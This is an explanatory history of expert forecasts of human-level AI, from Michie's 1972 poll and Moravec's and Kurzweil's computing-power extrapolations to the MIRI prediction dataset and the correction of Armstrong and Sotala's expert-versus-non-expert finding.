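Another Delphi study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), covered only AI. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, began by accepting that machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They listed products that progress in AI might lead to, and asked experts in the field when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially. They also asked whether each product's uses and effects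 were likely and desirable.

Asking for separate prototype and product dates removes a common ambiguity. Robot cars finished DARPA's desert course in 2005, but robot taxis did not carry paying passengers without a safety driver until about 2020. A prediction of "a robot car by 2005" would have been right about the prototype but about 15 years too early for the product. Gordon and Helmer's list mixes the two standards, with some items requiring "widespread use" and others only "availability".

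The study's questions covered more than human-level AI, so the results cannot show when the typical expert expected human-level AI. The main evidence for that is a poll from the year before.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

Donald Michie, who had taken half of McCarthy's side of the Levy bet, published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). The 67 people polled were British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". They estimated how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". They also estimated when the field would produce significant industrial spin-off, contribute to the study of the brain, and benefit from brain studies.

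Most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to decline. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

Michie warned that nobody had an objective basis for predicting progress, so he could only record opinions. He did not explain how the 67 respondents were chosen or how many people declined to answer. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, says on its page *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

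In the same article, 15 years before Moravec's book, Michie similarly argued that finding one's way around and using one's hands seem simple only because everyone is a grandmaster at them. He thought it would be much harder for a machine to go to the tobacconist and back than to the Moon and back. A few equations describe everything the computer has to deal with on the way to the Moon, but on the way to the shop the stairs may be blocked or the door locked.

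### People or percentages?

Two later reports give different results for the poll. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty, which add up to only 62%. Muehlhauser gives 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty, and 42% for more than fifty, which add up to 101% because of rounding. His figures come from a table published by Firschein and colleagues in 1973, which AI Impacts thinks describes the same poll.

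Müller and Bostrom's figures make sense as numbers of people. Michie published the answers only as lines on a graph, so a reader could easily mistake a count for a percentage, or misread the count by one or two.

Of all totals from 50 to 67, only 60 people could produce Muehlhauser's percentages, with 16 people making up 26.7%, 19 making up 31.7% and 25 making up 41.7%. Müller and Bostrom also list 19 and 25, but they give 18 for the first group instead of 16. The most likely counts are therefore 16, 19 and 25, with seven of the 67 people not answering. Using Müller and Bostrom's figures as counts would change no percentage by more than about two points.

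A smaller disagreement is about what the answer "20" meant. AI Impacts writes that almost all the participants expected to wait more than twenty years, which implies that those who chose "20" expected a longer wait. Muehlhauser's reading, that "20" meant up to twenty years, is better. "More than fifty" was a separate answer, so "50" must have meant up to fifty years, and "20" up to twenty.

### How the 1972 answers turned out

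The first two deadlines were 1992 and 2022, and both have now passed.

| Answer in 1972 | People | Share | Expected arrival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 16 | 27% | by 1992 | too early by at least 34 years |
| 20 to 50 years | 19 | 32% | 1992–2022 | too early by at least four years |
| more than 50 years | 25 | 42% | after 2022 | correct |

The 25 people in the last group deserve only limited credit. Their answer had no end date, so someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2500 both count as correct.

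The first two groups made up 35 of the 60 people who answered, so the median forecast was too early no matter when human-level AI arrives. This would still be true if the seven people who didn't answer had all said "more than fifty years", because 35 is just over half of 67.

If the 19 people in the middle group had spread their dates evenly between 1992 and 2022, the median for the whole poll would have been about 2014, a wait of 42 years. If AGI arrived in 2026, as some people say, the actual wait was 54 years, or 1.3 times the predicted wait. The ratio would be 1.5 for arrival in 2035 and 2.1 for arrival in 2060. All of these are much better than the ratio of 4 for Simon's chess forecast. The respondents apparently gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

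The typical respondent was also much more cautious than famous optimists such as Simon, who had allowed twenty years in 1960, and Minsky, who had allowed a generation in 1967. The comparison is not quite fair, because by 1972 many researchers had seen their early programs fail on harder problems, and no poll shows what they would have said in 1960.

The 1972 poll is more fairly compared with the letters that Lighthill received that year, which called an all-purpose intelligence possible in the 1980s. In the poll, only one person expected human-level AI within ten years, if Müller and Bostrom read the graph correctly, and almost three quarters expected it to take more than twenty. "Possible" is a weaker claim than "expected", which may explain part of the difference. People who write letters about the future of their field are also likely to be more excited about it than their colleagues.

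### Three polls after a gap of 33 years

The next poll Muehlhauser knew of after 1972 was from 2005, so there is no similar record of what experts expected during the expert-systems boom or the AI winter that followed.

William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the US National Science Foundation, ran the 2005 survey. He asked contributors to a series of reports on the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to estimate when a long list of possible advances would happen. One advance was having the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The median answer was 2085, or 80 years later. The group was small, and few of its members specialised in AI. Their answers were also estimates of when such a machine could be built, which might be before anyone built one.

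In 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the 1956 Dartmouth meeting. The audience included the surviving participants of that meeting, graduate students funded by DARPA and a few theorists. They answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers, James Moor and Carey Heckman, did not publish the votes but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three results.

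One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would "be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

| Answer in 2006 | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| more than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| never | 50 | 41% |

Of the 123 voters, 100 expected to wait more than 50 years or forever. The poll's wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 meeting, which McCarthy and Minsky helped to write. The proposal was based on the conjecture that scientists could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Two fifths of the voters at the anniversary appeared to reject this idea.

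They may have been rejecting only the word "every". A machine could do most jobs without simulating grief or a sense of humour, and someone who thinks human intelligence includes consciousness might answer "never" for that reason alone. The other votes suggest the wording mattered. When the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 49% said within fifty years or already, and 21% said never. When they asked the same about the brain's architecture, 46% said within fifty years and 14% said never. Only 19% had said within fifty years on the question about every aspect of intelligence. The number of voters ranged from 89 to 123 across the questions, so part of the difference may come from who voted.

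Most of these forecasts cannot be judged yet. The six people who said "within 10 years" had been proved wrong by the end of 2016. The next group has until 2031, and the one after that until 2056.

In August 2007, Bruce Klein asked people when they expected AI to exceed the human level. He worked for Novamente, a company that hoped to build general AI, and for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the effects of such machines. Müller and Bostrom describe the poll as informal. Klein received several hundred replies, and the middle answer was between 2030 and 2050. His respondents were far more optimistic than the audience at Dartmouth, even though he asked about a machine that surpasses people, which should take longer to build than one that equals them. The most likely explanation is that his respondents already followed the subject online and many were enthusiasts.

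### How much depends on the question and the audience

Three more surveys soon followed.

| Poll | Answers | What people had to date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 60 | intelligence at adult human level | about 2014 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | a small group | means to build the equivalent of a brain | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | simulation of every aspect of intelligence | after 2056 |
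| Klein, 2007 | several hundred | AI above human level | 2030–2050 |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | a machine that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | a machine able to do most human professions | 2040 |

The median forecasts in polls from 2005 to 2013 differ by up to 45 years. Most of this variation must come from differences in the questions and in who answered them, because expert opinion did not change that much in eight years.

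In the 2009 poll, forecasts varied with the task. The median year by which the same 21 respondents gave a machine an even chance of success was 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. They may have been wrong about the order as well as the dates, since a language model passed a five-minute version of the Turing test in 2025.

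The survey of 2012 and 2013 shows how forecasts varied with the group polled. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median 50% date was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2048 at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The philosophy conference had invited Hubert Dreyfus as a main speaker, and its members were often critical of claims about easy progress, so one might expect a gap of more than eight years between the two conference groups.

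The median for all respondents was 2040, ten years earlier than for the most-cited researchers. This is partly because 65% of the people at the conferences on general intelligence replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited researchers and 10% of the Greek association. The conference-goers made up only a fifth of the people invited but supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Quoting 2040 as the view of "AI experts" therefore gives heavy weight to the group most committed to building general AI.

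A median also does not show how much people disagree. The average date that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for an even chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because some of them named far-off years. A funder in 1972 who knew only the optimistic letters to Lighthill might have planned for general machine intelligence in the 1980s. He would have learned from the poll that 44 of the 60 people who answered did not expect it before 1992 and disagreed widely about how much longer it would take.

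## Dates worked out from the growth of computing power

The computer scientists in Michie's poll gave dates without having to show how they reached them. From the 1970s, a few forecasters tried to calculate the date by a method called hardware extrapolation. They estimated how much computing the brain does, then worked out when a computer that powerful would be cheap enough for AI research. The method appealed to them because the price of computing had fallen steadily for decades, whereas nobody could measure how close a program was to general intelligence.

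### Counting the doublings

If the computing power that a fixed sum buys keeps doubling at regular intervals, the calculation is

arrival year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain's power ÷ power of an affordable computer)

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known figures. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the brain at about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). A good personal computer at the time ran at very roughly 1,000 MIPS, so the brain was about 100,000 times as powerful. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 100,000. If computing power doubles every 18 months, this takes 25 years, until about 2023. If it doubles every two years, it takes 33 years, until about 2031.

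Moravec thought that computers in the late 1990s were doubling in power every 12 months. At that rate, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS in 2015, but he more cautiously expected them to reach it before 2030.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date surprisingly little. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the date shifts by log₂(10), or 3.3 doublings, which is only five years at 18 months each. A small error in the doubling time can matter more, since changing it from 18 months to two years delays the date by eight years.

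### From the retina to the whole brain

Nobody could measure the computing power of a whole brain, so Moravec started with a part whose job engineers had already copied. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its signals through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second, so it produces about ten million signals a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to produce each signal, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled this figure up to 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

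Moravec supported this figure by pointing to Deep Blue. He valued the work of its chess chips at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This support is weak because nobody knew the true fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

The step from the retina to the rest of the brain is the least certain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised, and that numbers of nerve cells are a better comparison than volumes. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many cells as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too low, but this is a mistake, because a smaller multiple gives a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. His separate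 estimate, based on the connections between groups of cells in the cortex, was a hundred times higher than Moravec's. Moravec replied that one large cell with many connections might do the work of fifty small ones, so volume was the better guide.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) calculated an upper limit for the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 100 billion MIPS. He used Moravec's figure as the lower limit.

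The table applies the formula to each estimate, starting with a 1,000-MIPS computer in 1998. The lowest estimate is Moravec's own from the 1980s, when he compared the number of cells in the brain and the retina.

| Estimate of the brain | MIPS | Doublings | Date at 18 months | Date at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 million | 13.3 | 2018 | 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million | 16.6 | 2023 | 2031 |
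| Sandberg, 1998 | 10 billion | 23.3 | 2033 | 2045 |
| Bostrom's upper limit, 1998 | 100 billion | 26.6 | 2038 | 2051 |

Some experts disagreed by far more than this. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells were so capable that the gap was a factor of ten billion. The two estimates are 23 doublings apart, or 35 years at 18 months per doubling.

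### How Moravec's date moved from 1986 to the 2020s

Moravec had used the same method long before, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), and forecast a much earlier date. He compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He estimated the gap once from the visual system and once from the number of nerve cells, and concluded that the brain was about a million times as powerful.

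Parts for a slightly weaker computer already cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million dollars would buy parts for a thousand. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years as mass production took hold, and tenfold in the next five. In 1986 a million dollars would therefore buy as much computing as a million of these machines, which would put human equivalence "within reach".

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains why he later changed the date. In the mid-1970s he imagined an effort like the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for one, so he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely. In *Mind Children* (1988) he tied the date to the arrival of a $10,000 computer with the brain's power, which he expected by 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 he tied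 it to a $1,000 one.

Assuming a cheaper machine makes the forecast date later. Going from a million dollars to $10,000 means waiting for the price of computing to fall another hundredfold, which takes ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold adds another five years. Moravec also stopped expecting prices to fall a hundredfold in five years. The forecaster is free to choose who will pay for the machine, and this choice changed Moravec's date more than anything he learned about the brain.

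His 1976 forecast of computing prices was too optimistic, even leaving aside the question of intelligence. It amounted to a trillion operations a second for a million dollars by 1986. By his own account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 to get ten trillion operations a second for about $6 million, a record low price. The price he had expected within ten years therefore took up to 28 years to reach, as much as 2.8 times as long.

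David Waltz, of the parallel-computer company Thinking Machines, also reasoned from hardware in a 1988 issue of *Daedalus*. Others thought that counting operations was the wrong approach. In the same issue, Reeke and Edelman argued that AI would eventually be possible only on machines organised quite differently from ordinary computers, with specialised hardware that adapts without programs. Like Dreyfus, they were wrong about this if today's language models count as AI.

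### Could a slow computer think slowly?

In 1976 Moravec compared AI to flight. An inventor with a weak engine has to get every detail of the wings right, but "with enough power anything will fly". He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on clever shortcuts because their computers were too weak for simple methods.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also believed that existing computers could reach it with good enough programs, though he conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

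McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. By those figures, a PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one image as thoroughly as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy reasoned that if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly.

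This argument is effective against the claim that researchers already had the right methods and only needed speed, but less effective against the claim that faster computers would help them find the methods. Someone who waits two days for each result can try about 200 ideas a year. Vinge accepted that a slow human-level mind was conceivable, but he expected developing the software to involve so many false starts that it would not succeed until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

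Moravec also used computing power to explain why AI had disappointed. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and more researchers shared them. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read print, take dictation and steer vehicles across country.

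The economist Robin Hanson questioned this explanation in the peer commentary. The successes Moravec cited were in chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge. If they were right, faster machines would not help much with those problems. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. He still thought computing power determined the pace of progress, but he agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormously powerful computers.

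### How long the software would take

The formula gives a date for the hardware, and forecasters made different assumptions about how soon a human-level program would follow. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, estimated the two separately. According to a summary of his 1985 paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he expected the hardware for a human-level machine to cost about $100,000 by 2005. But he gave a range of 2001 to 2055 for the machine itself, mainly because a general theory of problem solving might take one to fifty years to develop.

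In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely" on the hardware trend. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still thought this range reasonable. He considered the best counterargument to be that programmers might never learn to organise such powerful hardware. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Chess programs improved in roughly this way and still beat the world champion.

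Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He thought backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, was unpromising because it worked badly with more than a few thousand simulated cells. His date was excellent, since AlexNet started the deep-learning boom in 2012. But AlexNet had 650,000 simulated cells, and its makers trained it with backpropagation.

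Bostrom begins his paper by promising to outline the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, and readers often take this as his forecast. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had meant to present only the case in favour, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Moravec's forecast is also easy to misquote, because his date of "before 2030" was for the hardware. In the same paper he pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social life on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

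### Kurzweil's dates and his bet with Kapor

Ray Kurzweil made the most detailed forecasts of this kind. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. He allowed another ten years for software and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

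*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) keeps the date of 2029 and adds 2045 as the date of the "singularity", when Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to transform human life beyond recognition. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, traces these dates to his belief that the exponential growth behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, began long before chips existed and will outlast them. Kurzweil is unusual in having kept his 2029 date for more than a quarter of a century, whereas Good moved his date by 16 years over a period of eight years.

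In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor argued that people learn from having bodies and emotions, and that a machine could not make up for lacking them by reading. The bet requires a much stricter test than Turing's five minutes of questioning. Three judges each hold two-hour typed interviews with the computer and with three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations in 2025 therefore doesn't settle the bet.

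### How volunteers graded Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book also contains a set of predictions about everyday technology in 2009 and a similar set for 2019. In 2010 he graded the 2009 set himself. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which gave him a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied Dreyfus's predictions, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their 531 judgements, about 43% were "true" or "weakly true", about 43% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Armstrong thought this was quite good for ten-year predictions, many of them specific.

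He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made about 3,000 judgements. They rated more than half of the statements plainly false. For example, Kurzweil had expected people to routinely use virtual-reality displays in their glasses and contact lenses by then.

The volunteers may already have had opinions about Kurzweil, and with only nine of them, a few strict or lenient graders could have noticeably changed the 2009 result. But they had less reason than he did to interpret vague wording in his favour. Neither percentage is strong evidence about his date for human-level AI, because most of the statements were about products. The success of a product such as a wearable screen depends on whether people want it as well as on the price of computing.

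### Did the computers arrive on time?

Forecasts for the largest computers were very accurate. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to reach Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. He expected one to reach his upper limit of 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and supercomputers in China and the United States did so between 2016 and 2018.

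Moravec's forecast for cheap computers has come true for graphics cards but not for main processors. By 2020, ten years before his deadline, a graphics card costing about $700 could do around 10¹⁴ simple, low-precision calculations a second. The main processor of a desktop computer still runs at only about a million MIPS, a hundredth of the speed he forecast. Moravec meant general-purpose machines. When a commentator named Dan Clemmensen suggested in 1998 that specialised chips might get there first, Moravec replied that their advantage might not last. The advantage has lasted, and the graphics card is the fairer comparison for AI because neural networks consist mostly of simple multiplications and additions.

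Kurzweil's hardware date was too early. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 fell short of his 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by a factor of roughly 100 or more, even counting low-precision calculations. Closing that gap would take at least seven doublings, or ten years.

Nobody can yet check the estimates of the brain's computing power, because neuroscientists still disagree about how much of a nerve cell's activity matters for thinking. A program that matched people wouldn't settle the question, since it would show only how much computing that program needs.

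### Did the programs follow?

The assumption that intelligent software would quickly follow adequate hardware has proved wrong, at least in its simplest form. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, supercomputers have been powerful enough since 2005, yet people still dispute in 2026 whether any machine has human-level intelligence. In 2024 the company xAI connected 100,000 Nvidia chips in one data centre, each capable of about 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second. Together they have the computing power of a million brains by Moravec's estimate, or a thousand by Bostrom's upper limit.

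But deep learning strongly supports a looser version of the idea. Backpropagation and the type of network behind AlexNet had existed since the 1980s. They became the best way to recognise images only in 2012, when researchers could train a large network on two graphics cards in under a week. Larger language models then gained abilities that smaller ones of similar design lacked. McCarthy was wrong to think the computers of 1976 might be enough, at least for any method found since.

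The formula's main flaw was that it compared the brain with the computer that runs a finished program and left out the computing needed to train that program. A brain working at 10¹⁴ operations a second for thirty years performs about 10²³ operations. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2022. A computer with the power Moravec estimated for the brain would have needed about 800 years to train it.

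Moravec partly foresaw this. He wrote that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the results into every machine. He also argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when ordinary people were so plentiful. But because a trained model can be copied, as he had noted of robots, a company can recover the cost of training it by selling its services to millions of customers. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on training one model.

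This spending is why AI did not have to wait for cheap home computers. The computation used for training grew five millionfold between AlexNet and PaLM, whereas doubling every 18 months would have increased it only about a hundredfold. The remaining factor of 50,000 came from buying more chips, running them for longer and designing them for training.

Hanson's objection about knowledge also turned out to matter. Language models need trillions of words of text, which were available only because people had spent decades putting their writing on the internet for other reasons. Researchers also needed new ideas, such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use. The formula includes neither text nor ideas. Sarma and colleagues describe current forecasting models of the same family as projecting trends in investment and training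 as well as processing power. These models' central dates for AGI are in the 2030s.

### How near the dates look in late 2026

| Forecast | Date | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: brain's power for $1 million | 1986 | up to 18 years late |
| Moravec, 1988: brain's power for $10,000 | 2020–2030 | early, with graphics cards |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
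| Moravec, 1998: brain's power for $1,000 | before 2030 | met, if graphics cards count |
| Moravec, 1998: machines match people at everything | about 2048 | open |
| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer at his lower limit | 2004–2008 | correct |
| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer at his upper limit | 2015–2024 | correct |
| Kurzweil, 1999: brain's power for $1,000 | 2019 | too early |
| Kurzweil, 1999: machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | open under the rules of his bet |

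The open forecasts look much better than they did in 2010, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most people at Vinge's workshop accepted Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Bostrom used it as his lower limit. Bostrom also thanked Hanson and Sandberg for their suggestions. These forecasters belonged to what Muehlhauser calls a "tight-knit group of futurists", so a mistake by one of them could easily have spread to the others. The method also gave 1986 before it gave the 2020s, and people who cite its success tend to leave out the earlier date.

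If human-level AI arrives by 2030, as Legg and the AI Futures Project think likely, these will be among the most accurate long-range forecasts in the field. If it arrives in 2047, the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it will have taken 48 years instead of the thirty Kurzweil forecast, a ratio of 1.6. That would still be far closer than Simon's chess forecast, which had a ratio of 4. Moravec's forecast of half a century would be almost exactly right.

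## Collections of predictions and what their statistics show

People tend to remember the forecasts that failed most badly, so a handful of famous examples is a poor sample. To get a better one, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a large collection of forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) reported that experts contradict one another, that they most often expect human-level AI to be 15 to 25 years away, and that their forecasts look the same as those of non-experts. People still cite the last finding, although it came from a misread spreadsheet.

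### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. According to Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*, Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the work. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so people usually call the collection the MIRI dataset.

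Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median expert's date if the forecast summarised several experts' views. If a forecaster dated only a machine below human level or one far above it, Armstrong used that date unchanged, because the two kinds were about equally common. By these rules, Good's "c. 1994 ± 10" becomes 1994, and his ultraintelligent machine counts as human-level AI.

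Small differences in wording can move such a date by decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of two people who predict AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably agree, but if Armstrong read the second phrase as a range, its midpoint would be fifty years earlier. He read extracts from the sources to settle unclear cases and published the data so that others could make their own estimates. One entry is his own forecast from 2007, which gave the year 2207. He classed it as non-expert and no longer stands by it.

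### The twenty-year pattern

Armstrong and Sotala treated 62 forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert. Human-level AI was predicted to be 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and three were later than 2100.

A common explanation for the twenty-year pattern is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something that will matter soon, but will probably have retired before anyone can prove the forecast wrong. Armstrong and Sotala called their figures only weak evidence that experts prefer this range, and nearly two thirds of all the forecasts fell outside it.

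Armstrong and Sotala also found 15 forecasts that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the late 1980s. These had much the same spread of horizons as the full set of 95, so the two suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the failures were bound to include few long horizons. A forecast made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was shorter than 22 years. The 15 failures were also part of the set they were compared with. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that comparing failed forecasts with all forecasts is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones.

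### The Maes–Garreau law

Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

The law failed two tests. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) named a year within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts compared forecasters' ages with their horizons. If the law were true, young people would give longer horizons than old people because they expect to live longer, and the correlation between age and horizon would be close to −1. It was −0.017, so the two were almost unrelated.

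### A misread column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of the options, but not which forecasters were experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this label seems to cover both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. In the data, 62 forecasts had the label and 33 did not, the same numbers as in the supposed expert and non-expert groups.

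The groups therefore made little sense. An expert who gave reasons for a date usually ended up in the non-expert group. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article, and the non-expert group included the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again, using AI Impacts' four categories of forecaster. AGI researchers are people who work specifically on general machine intelligence.

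| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Grace thought the groups looked fairly different. Armstrong agreed that AGI researchers were optimistic and the "others" pessimistic, but he saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others". He warned that the data was very sparse. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts. If so, the 54% for AGI researchers represents seven forecasts and the 13% for the "others" represents one.

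Even if the labels had been correct, the data would not have shown that experts and non-experts forecast alike. With groups of 62 and 33, the five-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Experts might have been much more or much less likely than non-experts to choose the twenty-year range.

Sotala accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant. But in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) argued that three other reasons for distrusting experts' dates still held: experts disagree widely, many of their past forecasts were wrong, and psychologists have found that people rarely become good at this kind of task. The disagreement and the psychological findings are good reasons, but the failed forecasts are a weaker one because of censoring.

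Not everyone who cites the paper mentions the correction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, repeats the claim that experts' predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" without noting the error beside it. It also dates the collection to "prior to 2015", although the data ends in 2012. Armstrong and Sotala's paper was reprinted in 2015.

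Sarma and colleagues are more careful. In discussing expert surveys, they cite the twenty-year pattern but not the comparison with non-experts. They warn that the pattern comes from a limited dataset, and they cite AI Impacts on selection effects, though not on the 2016 correction. But they also write that forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away "regardless of when asked". The data can hardly show this, because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another.

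### Sixty-five forecasts, read in two ways

AI Impacts had already edited the collection, leaving 65 forecasts. It removed duplicates, the results of large surveys, which had counted as single predictions, and forecasts that the same person had made less than ten years apart. It also removed some that were not about general AI and some that the collectors had gathered in a biased way, and added a few that they had missed.

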